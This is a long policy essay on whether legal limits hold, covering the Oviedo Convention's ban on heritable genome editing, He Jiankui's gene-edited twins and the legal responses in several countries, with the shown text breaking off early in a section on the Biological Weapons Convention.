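The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, is the main treaty that forbids heritable changes to the human genome. It binds the states that ratify it, whereas governments are free to ignore a declaration from UNESCO or the UN. Many countries outside the treaty forbid the same changes in their own laws, which raises the question of whether the treaty adds anything to national law.

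### Two articles and a protocol

Europe's justice ministers suggested a convention in 1990. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), a working party under Michael Abrams of Britain began drafting it in 1992, and the Council adopted the final text in November 1996. The drafters finished before the public had heard of Dolly the cloned sheep, and long before CRISPR gene editing.

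Article 13 allows a human genome to be modified only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. A clinic may not edit the genes in a healthy athlete's muscles to make him stronger, even though his children would not inherit the change. The drafters wrote "aim" because chemotherapy and radiotherapy can damage a patient's eggs or sperm, and they didn't want to outlaw cancer treatment. Governments may make exceptions to some of the convention's rules to protect public health or safety, but not to Article 13.

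Lawyers can argue about the same word. Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019), in *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, contend that people often misinterpret the text. A doctor who edited an embryo to cure a disease might say that the aim was to treat the future child, and that any effect on the child's own descendants was incidental, as with radiotherapy. This seems strained, because under the convention's explanatory report nobody may modify sperm or eggs for fertilisation, though by its own terms the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

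Governments disagreed much more about embryos, so they left most of that subject to national law. Article 18 lets each state decide whether to allow embryo research, but states that allow it must give the embryo "adequate protection" and may not let researchers create embryos for research. The convention also gives rights to "everyone", but each country defines the word for itself because the drafters couldn't agree on a definition.

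In January 1998, less than eleven months after the news of Dolly, the Council opened for signature a protocol that bans any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another. It too leaves the definition of "human being" to national law. Spain ratified the protocol in 2000 and in 2007 allowed researchers to use nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells. Spanish law forbids creating embryos solely for research, but it treats nuclear transfer as a way of activating an egg rather than creating an embryo. Unlike the UN's members, the Council's members let each country decide how to treat research cloning. They got a treaty, but what it bans varies from country to country.

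### How states with different laws could join

A state may enter a reservation to a particular article only if one of its existing laws conflicts with that article, and it must describe the law. It can't exempt itself in general terms or reserve the right to pass a conflicting law later.

Most of the reservations, like Denmark's, concern bone marrow, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention on human rights and biomedicine*). The convention lets children donate only to a brother or sister, but France also lets them donate to a cousin, uncle or aunt. Türkiye entered a reservation because its law is stricter than the convention and doesn't let children donate at all. Armenia allows parents who already have three children of one sex to choose the sex of the next. No state has entered a reservation to Article 13 or 18.

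The convention is also a minimum standard, so parties may protect people more strictly than it requires. A state can ratify the convention without its protocols, but it can't ratify a protocol without the convention. Seven parties have not joined the protocol on cloning, including France, although its own law forbids cloning. The Council later used a similar framework design for its convention on artificial intelligence.

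The Council of Europe listed these positions in November 2025, and Verdragenbank still showed the same 31 parties to the convention in August 2026.

| Position | Number of Council members | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified the convention and the cloning protocol | 24 | Spain, Greece, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and 19 others |
| Ratified the convention only | 7 | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Denmark, France, San Marino, Serbia |
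| Signed the convention but did not ratify it | 6 | Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Never signed | 9 | Austria, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Britain, Germany, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco |

Andorra and Armenia are the only states to have ratified the convention since 2017. A member can leave by giving a little over three months' notice, but none has left.

### Britain, Germany and Russia

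Britain found the convention too strict. Since 1990 British law has let researchers create embryos for research under licence, which Article 18 forbids. Britain could have entered a reservation for that law, but it would not have covered any more permissive law that Parliament passed later. In 2015 Parliament approved mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF for women who might otherwise pass on a disease through their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Doctors use a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. These contain a little DNA of their own, which a daughter born this way can pass to her children. If Britain had joined the convention in 1997, opponents of the technique could have argued that Article 13 prohibited it.

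Germany found the text too lax. Many Germans objected to an article that allows research on people who cannot consent, such as patients with dementia, even if the research won't benefit them directly. The article requires the risk and burden to be minimal, but after the medical experiments of the Nazi period, they still found it hard to accept. Critics also disliked that the convention leaves room for embryo research.

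Germany could have joined and kept its stricter laws, since the convention sets only minimum standards. The convention's critics feared that joining would endorse the lower standard and put pressure on German law. Costa Rica and its allies objected to the Belgian draft at the UN for much the same reason, but that draft had not much worried Germany. Governments are evidently not consistent about what they think a treaty endorses.

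Russia belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 until it was expelled in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and never signed the convention. To join now, it would need an invitation supported by every party with a seat on the Council's Committee of Ministers, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the Holy See helped to prepare the text and could sign without an invitation, but none of them has. The convention's parties have therefore never included states as hostile to each other as the Cold War powers were.

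### The re-examination of Article 13

The drafters expected the science to change, so they required a committee to re-examine the convention within five years of its entry into force and at intervals after that. CRISPR gave the committee a good reason to look at Article 13. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017) described deliberate germline editing as crossing a line that people viewed as "ethically inviolable". The Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, then recommended that the remaining states ratify the convention. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS at the Oviedo Convention's 20th Anniversary* notes that the Assembly also offered those states the fallback of banning pregnancies with edited embryos in national law.

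The formal review began in November 2020. By June 2021 the committee had decided against changing Article 13, and its successor adopted clarifications a year later. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) confirms that the article applies to both research and treatment. Scientists may edit embryos in the laboratory to study disease if an ethics body or regulator approves, but nobody may use those embryos for procreation if the aim was to alter descendants' genomes. The committee also tied "disease" to recognised medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification, which makes it harder to pass off an enhancement as a treatment.

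These clarifications settle the practical question for most lawyers, but they keep the word "aim" and only add to a report that was never authoritative. Governments can ask the European Court of Human Rights for an opinion on what the convention means. In 2019 the Court received its first request for an opinion, about psychiatric treatment, and it declined to answer.

An amendment would need a two-thirds majority in the committee and approval by the Committee of Ministers, and would bind only the states that accepted it. Nobody appears to have formally proposed one since. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* lists nothing on the subject after the conclusions of October 2022.

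### What binding force could add

Parties must provide penalties for breaches and courts that can stop a breach quickly, but the convention has no inspectors and no sanctions for a government that neglects these duties. The Council's secretary general may ask a government to explain how its law carries out the convention, and the government must answer. Patients can't sue in the European Court under the convention itself, although the Court can consider the same facts if they also amount to a breach of the older European Convention on Human Rights.

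Supporters of treaties can cite tobacco control as an example of what binding law adds. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay defended one of its tobacco-control measures before a tribunal, where citing the world tobacco treaty proved extremely important. It also says that treaties bring legitimacy and a permanent staff, but that negotiations are expensive and may fail.

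Oviedo has some influence of this kind, but it doesn't always depend on ratification. In 2004 the European Court heard a case about a severely disabled boy whom British doctors had treated against his mother's wishes. Britain had never signed the convention, but the judges compared British rules on consent with its standards, much as they might have done with a non-binding declaration.

### Hoffman's study of treaties

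The broadest evidence on whether treaties work is a 2022 study in the journal PNAS, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, led by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, he explains that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. According to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

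These studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). It then pooled the results and looked for features associated with success.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on human rights, security, the environment, humanitarian crises or maritime issues. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with less. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fining a country or expelling it from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures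 for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

Oviedo is a human rights treaty without sanctions against states, so these findings suggest it would have little effect. Trade treaties worked even without formal enforcement, perhaps because a government that breaks one can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return. Oviedo's members could hardly retaliate in the same way, because if France allowed edited babies, Norway would not hurt France by allowing them too.

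The timing of the effects is an even bigger problem for the case for binding law. The team found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when measuring from its entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier suggest that negotiation and publicity may have more effect than legal obligation. If so, governments might get much of the benefit by negotiating a non-binding declaration, unless they only take negotiations seriously when the result will bind them.

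There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. A z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so it doesn't measure how much good a treaty did. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied many of these treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit. But the team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, committed it in advance to comparing treaties by subject, enforcement and number of members, so it is unlikely to have chosen those comparisons because they gave striking results.

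The underlying studies also disagree. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* mentions earlier work by Beth Simmons, an American scholar of international law, who found weak evidence that ratifying that treaty improved measles vaccination. In *What's Right with Human Rights*, Simmons maintains that human rights law has changed behaviour in many cases. In *Treaties and Human Rights*, Chilton and Posner (2018) accept that newer studies find improvements after ratification, but suspect that long-term trends explain them.

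Much of this disagreement is about selection. Governments tend to join treaties they already intend to obey, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can overstate a treaty's effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) reasonably replies that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards.

### Members compared with non-members

The Oviedo Convention mostly attracted states that had little to give up by ratifying it. It prohibits creating embryos for research, and Britain, Belgium and Sweden, which all allow this in some circumstances, have not ratified. Norway, a member, and Germany, a non-member, both forbid heritable changes to the human genome, and German law punishes them with up to five years in prison. Nobody has reported a gene-edited baby in either country, and a world survey of such laws found bans in many other countries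 outside the convention. Members and non-members with similar laws have therefore behaved alike on Article 13's main prohibition.

Mitochondrial donation is a harder test, because some people wanted it and clinics could do it. Britain allowed it by an act of Parliament and licensed it case by case. In 2019 a clinic in Athens announced the birth of a boy after using a related technique to treat infertility, although Greece had been one of the first states to ratify the convention. It is uncertain whether this broke Article 13. The technique leaves the DNA in the cell's nucleus unaltered, and the British government doesn't count it as genetic modification. A boy also can't normally pass on his mitochondria, but the clinic had not limited the treatment to male embryos. Another member that objected could have asked the European Court for an opinion, but the convention gave it no way to make Greece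 stop.

The treaty may matter more if a member's parliament wants to allow heritable editing. Germany, which has not joined the treaty, could do this by changing its own law. France would also have to persuade the other parties to amend Article 13, or announce publicly that it was leaving and wait about three months. That is a modest obstacle, though it might give opponents time to organise. No member has tried to allow heritable editing, so nobody knows whether the treaty would stop one that did.

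## Whether the limits changed what was done: gene-edited babies

Most countries that have a rule on heritable genome editing forbid it, whether or not they belong to the Oviedo Convention. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit it and none explicitly permits it. The convention then had 29 parties, so at least 46 countries outside it, including China and the United States, had some kind of ban.

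Some people have been both able and willing to break the limit on gene-edited babies, which was never true of the bans on human cloning. A Chinese scientist broke it in 2018, a Russian wanted to follow him, and several American companies now hope to edit embryos for parents.

### What the survey counted

Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher, wrote the survey with a colleague at Dalhousie University and two members of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that favours strict limits. Katie Hasson, one of the four, describes the method in the center's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. The four examined 126 documents, from statutes and treaties to guidelines. Ninety-six countries had relevant documents, but only 78 had a policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Seventy of those prohibited it outright,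 five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and three had rules that they could not classify.

Countries agree much less about embryo-editing research. Of the 96 countries, 56 had no policy on it, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), 11 permitted it and six had unclear rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. China, Japan, Britain and the United States permitted it. Governments had also disagreed about embryos at the UN, and in both cases each decided for itself.

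These examples come from *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (2020), which give the wording used to categorize each country so that readers can check the decisions.

| Country | What the text forbids | Category for heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Knowingly altering an embryo's genome so that descendants can inherit the change | Prohibited |
| Chile | "All eugenic practices", except genetic counselling | Prohibited |
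| Benin | Any method of assisted procreation that the law does not mention | Prohibited |
| Burundi | Genetic manipulation that would "denature the human species" | Prohibited |
| United States | Spending federal money to acknowledge an application for a trial | Prohibited |
| Colombia | Altering human genes for purposes other than treatment, diagnosis or certain research | Prohibited with exceptions |

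Canada's law clearly prohibits heritable genome editing, but Benin's would cover almost any new fertility treatment, whether or not it altered a gene. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most of the laws in force are older than gene editing and don't mention it. These laws therefore don't show that 75 governments considered CRISPR and rejected it. Colombia's exception for treatment might cover the use that most supporters of embryo editing want to start with.

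Guillaume Levrier, who studies the politics of genome editing, challenged the categories assigned to France, Mexico and Japan. In *Response to Levrier*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) complained that he had relied on a report, unspecified debates in the French parliament and comments on social media instead of policy documents. They also thought he had misunderstood the project. They had classified and counted the texts, and had not tried to predict how a court or parliament might change a rule or to put each rule in its national context.

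That is a fair defence of the count, but it also means we can learn little from a count. Until 2026, for example, Japan's guidelines forbade anyone to put an edited embryo into a uterus, but a doctor who ignored them faced no penalty. Levrier's own view, in *Levrier guest post on CRISPR Consensus Meeting*, is that nobody has yet designed a mechanism that could prevent germline editing.

The total has probably changed little since 2020. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) confirms that still no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable genome editing. Penalties have changed more, because China and Japan have both added prison terms to rules that were once only guidelines.

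### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed before 2018

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou became the first to edit human embryos in a laboratory. The team used unviable embryos that hospitals had discarded, and edited a gene involved in beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the team's paper, and most Western scientists disapproved of the research, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended the experiment, though he thought heritable editing should be prohibited. Western scientists later came closer to his view of the research, and within five years scientists had published more than ten papers on editing human embryos.

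Neither side wanted anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Later in 2015 the American national academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences organised the first international summit on human gene editing. The organisers declared that clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

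### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist and entrepreneur at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began assembling a secret team in June 2016, according to a provincial investigation quoted in *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). From March 2017 he recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. He planned to make their children resistant to the virus by editing the embryos' CCR5 gene, which encodes a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells.

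The children did not need gene editing to avoid getting HIV from their fathers. Washing a father's sperm before IVF prevents him from passing on the virus, and He Jiankui's team did this. He did not tell the couples that washing would have been enough, and the consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. He also concealed from them his interests in genetics companies.

Chinese regulations barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place. He Jiankui also forged the ethics approval. The hospital named on it denied ever reviewing the study. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, many of the IVF technicians and obstetricians probably did not know what they were working on.

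He announced the birth of twin girls on YouTube on 25 November 2018, and told the second international summit, in Hong Kong, that another woman was pregnant. A Chinese court later confirmed a third birth. The editing gave neither twin the mutation he wanted, and Chen and colleagues report unintended changes elsewhere in the twins' genomes. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that all three children were "healthy, beautiful babies", but Zimmer (2026) notes that no one has independently evaluated them.

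The rule He Jiankui most clearly broke was a 2003 guideline from two Chinese ministries that prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo. The guideline had no legal force.

Dave Karpf imagined a secret cloning project much like this one, and he was right that it would need fraud to get past ordinary institutions. But he may have overestimated how much the need for fraud would deter an ambitious scientist.

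### The people who knew

He Jiankui told a number of scientists and others, mostly outside China, about the experiment in advance. Commentators have called this group his "circle of trust". Some reacted badly and others more warmly, but none made the experiment public.

Chen and colleagues argue that these people share some of the blame. They could not have known about the forged papers, but they knew that He Jiankui was editing and implanting embryos. By then every major scientific body had called this premature, and he had written much the same himself a few weeks before he began. If one of them had spoken up early enough, there might have been no births, and even a later warning could have prevented the third.

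The scientists who knew about the experiment had reasons for keeping quiet. Scientists expect colleagues to respect confidences, and those known as informers can lose collaborators. There was also no obvious place for an American biologist, for example, to report an experiment in Shenzhen. Chen and colleagues support an international body to receive such reports, which would at least fix the last problem. The episode gives reason to doubt that scientists will police one another across borders, as they had seemed to do at Asilomar, because those who knew about the experiment shared the norm, at least on paper, and still left others to enforce it.

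### How China responded

*People's Daily Online*, an official outlet, celebrated the twins as "a historical breakthrough", then quickly deleted the story as criticism mounted. Much of that criticism came from inside China. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) quotes a statement by 122 Chinese scientists who called the experiment a major blow to the reputation of their country's life sciences and unfair to honest researchers.

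On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. The charge was illegal medical practice. Cook's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* cites the writer Shao Bowen's argument that this charge stretched the law, because no statute forbade what He Jiankui had done. Shao thought the prosecutors mainly wanted to show that China would not tolerate such experiments.

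Lawmakers then filled the gap. In 2020 they added an article on genome and embryo research to the Civil Code, and that December they amended the criminal law to forbid implanting an edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal. In 2023 ministries widened the rules on ethical review.

In July 2024 a subcommittee of China's new national ethics committee issued guidelines that call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" at present. Scientists may propose it only after they have weighed the risks against the benefits and the alternatives, settled the questions of safety and effectiveness, and won broad social consensus. The 2015 summit in Washington set the same conditions in nearly the same words. Its statement was not binding, but it became official Chinese guidance within nine years, even as relations between the US and Chinese governments got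 much worse.

Zou and colleagues think the new guidelines are friendlier to innovation than earlier Chinese policy, since they describe a route to eventual approval. They also complain that three agencies share responsibility for genome editing and none leads. Chen and colleagues doubted that new rules had changed the research culture the state had promoted. The state had selected He Jiankui for its Thousand Talents Plan, a programme for promising scientists, and encouraged researchers to turn discoveries into companies and world firsts.

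### Denis Rebrikov's plans in Russia

In 2019, Denis Rebrikov, who ran a genome-editing laboratory at a Moscow fertility clinic, said he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too. Rebrikov proposed to correct a gene that causes hearing loss and argued that the decision belonged to parents rather than scientists. His medical case was stronger than He Jiankui's, at least for couples in which both partners are deaf because of the same gene, because embryo screening can't help them.

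Rebrikov announced his plans, so Russia's health ministry could refuse them under its 2012 decree. Zou and colleagues report that he never received approval and has not carried out the experiment. Russia had not signed the Oviedo Convention, and its relations with the West had been poor since it annexed Crimea in 2014, but it still declined to allow the kind of experiment China had just punished.

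Rebrikov is a competent scientist who said he wanted to break the limit and then didn't. The history of cloning has no similar case. But he is only one person, and he might have dropped the idea for other reasons.

### Whether the norm failed

There is a good case that the limits failed. China's rule against implanting modified embryos was fifteen years old when the twins were born, but neither the rule nor anyone He Jiankui told had stopped him. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, it is still unclear how much institutional support he had. The authorities announced their investigation only after he had described the experiment on YouTube. A scientist who cared less about fame might never have been caught, because a child with an edited gene looks like any other.

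No rule prevents every breach, so how governments responded to this one is better evidence of whether rival states can share a limit. China imprisoned He Jiankui, a scientist it had promoted, and made it a crime to do what had previously only breached a guideline. It could have defended him as a pioneer, as *People's Daily Online* briefly did. Other governments could have relaxed their own rules for fear of falling behind, but Russia refused to let Rebrikov go ahead. Nobody has verifiably produced another gene-edited baby in the eight years since He's experiment. Governments seem to have enforced the norm rather than let it collapse, although they acted late and relied heavily on He's own publicity.

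The norm was also easy to enforce, because China gave up nothing useful by disowning He Jiankui. He had tried to prevent an infection that clinics could already prevent, and he hadn't made the edit he intended. It would have been much harder to imprison someone who had found a safe way to spare children a fatal disease.

### Calls for a moratorium

In 2019 Eric Lander, then director of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, led a call in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. According to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, 17 scientists and ethicists from seven countries backed it, including Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped to develop CRISPR. Under the proposal, each country would voluntarily commit not to approve heritable editing unless certain conditions were met.

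Few scientists wanted gene-edited babies immediately, but many did not want a moratorium either. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He Jiankui's experiment but concluded in the same week that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, the Oregon cloning researcher, and his colleagues argued that heritable editing had great potential. A World Health Organization advisory committee said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed but did not recommend a moratorium, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a moratorium would be practical and weighs it against binding law and what the paper calls an informed adaptive consensus.

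The two sides differed mainly over what scientists should do in the meantime. Supporters of a pathway thought scientists would have less reason to act alone if they knew which standards they had to meet. Those who wanted a halt feared that a pathway would shift the debate to how to proceed before anyone had decided whether to. The pathway has had more influence on official documents. In 2020 a commission with members from ten countries, including China, the United States and Britain, made 11 recommendations on how clinical use might one day begin. A year later the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its list of prohibited work to a new category, "currently not permitted".

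The WHO committee published its governance framework in 2021. It described legal tools countries could use, and proposed registries of trials and a confidential way to report malpractice, which the circle of trust had lacked. It also promised a review after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no review had appeared by the end of 2025. The third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that neither the evidence on safety nor the public debate was complete.

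The demand for a halt returned in May 2025, when three organisations that represent the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, in response to news of companies that wanted to edit embryos (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt restate the reasons in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026): little medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved ethical questions. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force.

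Self-interest gives these organisations a good reason to enforce the norm. Their members develop gene therapies for patients who are already born, and another scandal over gene-edited babies could damage public trust in all gene editing.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur who had been married to He Jiankui, announced a company called Manhattan Project. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to say publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. It was renamed Manhattan Genomics and shut down in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict". Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under ethical oversight. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin is trying to show that the benefits of its technique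 outweigh the risks.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes two competitors. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, presents itself as a research company concerned with serious disease. Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence a key part of its pitch.

The medical market is tiny. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would almost certainly pass the disorder to every embryo. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, because of sickle-cell disease, but investors are unlikely to have them in mind as customers. In a 2025 talk in Berkeley, Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, showed a slide that read germline modification "is Only for Enhancement",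 and said that almost everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing could produce them, because a great many genes and much else affect intelligence. But parents might pay for an attempt, and low demand would then no longer protect the limit.

### The American spending rule

These companies' main legal obstacle in the United States is the Aderholt Amendment, a budget clause that keeps the FDA from reviewing trials of heritable editing. Congress has renewed it every year for about a decade. The clause forbids the agency even to acknowledge an application. A trial of a new drug can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, so if Congress had only forbidden the FDA to reply, trials might have started by default. Congress prevented this by treating any such application as never received.

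The rule nearly lapsed in 2019. Sanford Bishop, the Democratic chair of the relevant House subcommittee, left it out of his draft, and Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that it blocked every application regardless of merit. Both then agreed to restore it. Bishop had come to see it as a safeguard until other committees dealt with the question properly, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Those committees still haven't done so, and the rule appears again as Section 734 of the fiscal 2027 bill, as FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports.

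Ben Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar, told Undark that the amendment has "held a line" and allowed time for a debate on whether the ban should be permanent. The amendment has lasted partly because renewing it is easier than having that debate. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise it, and some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might be sympathetic, since it favors deregulation and IVF.

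A company could also move abroad. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Undark cites, and Bootstrap Bio has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry thought that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Mitochondrial donation, or "three-person IVF", is a precedent. It is prohibited in the United States, but clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely, according to an investigation by the news site STAT that the Center for Genetics and Society reported in November 2026.

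Patents offer some protection, because the Broad Institute's written licences for its CRISPR tools forbid using them to modify the human germline. Investors may care about this clause because a company that breaks it could be sued, but a small clinic abroad probably wouldn't care.

### Better tools for editing embryos

Safety has been the easiest argument for the limit, because people who disagree about other arguments can accept it. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR to try to correct a mutation that causes blindness in human embryos. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the entire chromosome carrying the gene.

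In June 2026 Egli and his colleagues reported much better results with base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and nicks one strand instead of cutting both. They altered two genes, one linked to cholesterol and one to fetal haemoglobin, sometimes both in the same embryo, and found none of the extensive damage they had seen before. But the editor missed its target in some cells, leaving embryos with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so it can't be sure the rest are correct. *Nature* published the study in September. Štěpán Jeřábek, its first author, stresses in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team wanted to understand how embryos repair DNA, and that many safety questions remain.

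Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos and makes predictions about traits such as height and intelligence, will help pay for the next stage because the federal government does not fund such research. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, argues in *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) that American funding limits have left much of this work to private interests.

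Opinion may be moving too. A Boston journalist, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes hearing over the past year from scientists who privately think it is time to relax about embryo editing. Most are too timid to say so in public, which suggests that the norm still has some force but may have less support than public statements imply.

### Japan and South Africa

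Japan responded to the same developments by making its rules stricter. A government panel concluded in December 2025 that guidelines without penalties were not enough, according to Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025). On 17 July 2026, parliament passed a law that forbids implanting an edited embryo in a human or an animal, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen (about $64,000), or both. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that the law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells.

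Embryo-editing research remains legal in Japan, but scientists must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before starting, and the government can order changes or stop the work. The panel also wanted to keep open the possibility of clinical use later. Although no treaty required it, Japan and China have arrived at much the same position. Both can imprison people who start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, both allow laboratory research, and neither has promised that the ban will be permanent.

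South Africa briefly seemed to be moving toward allowing heritable editing. Its 2024 health research guidelines included a section on the practice that Zou and colleagues found more encouraging than other countries' rules. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, and in 2025 the National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to permit the practice.

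Section 57 of South Africa's National Health Act forbids people to manipulate the genetic material of embryos, but its heading is about reproductive cloning, and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers editing. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, wants the country to treat heritable editing as part of the reproductive autonomy that its constitution protects, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. He cites a recent South African ruling on choosing a child's sex through IVF. If a court agreed with him, South Africa could become the first country to give people a legal way to have gene-edited babies. It belongs to no treaty that would prevent this.

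## Whether a ban can hold between military rivals without inspection: biological weapons

A government that forbids gene-edited babies runs no military risk if another country allows them. Giving up biological weapons is riskier, because a rival could secretly keep some and use them in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed a treaty in 1972 that banned the weapons completely, without inspections. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty is still in force, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

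### Why the Cold War rivals could agree

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them, and many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. In the 1960s diplomats discussed a ban on possessing either type but made little progress, because armies still valued chemical weapons. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, while admitting that nobody had a reliable way to verify a ban. The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty would make it easier to put off a ban on chemical weapons.

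President Nixon helped to break the deadlock on 25 November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he said the decision followed a review of more than six months, the first of its kind in over 15 years. He said the weapons could start global epidemics, and he supported the British draft treaty. He kept America's chemical weapons, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first.

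Doubts about the military value of germs made this easier. A commander can't be sure when a disease will take hold or whom it will reach, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that germs might one day give poor countries a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so a country with a nuclear arsenal would be better off if nobody had biological weapons.

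The American weapons worked, however, even if the country could do without them. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that the programme "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon ended it.

The Soviet Union agreed to a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971, and it and the United States submitted identical drafts that August. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. By then the United States had destroyed its stockpile, so it lost little by joining, and even an unreliable Soviet promise was better than none. Nixon had assured Americans that their intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. The agencies were suspicious of the Soviet Union but badly underestimated its programme.

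### A ban based on purpose

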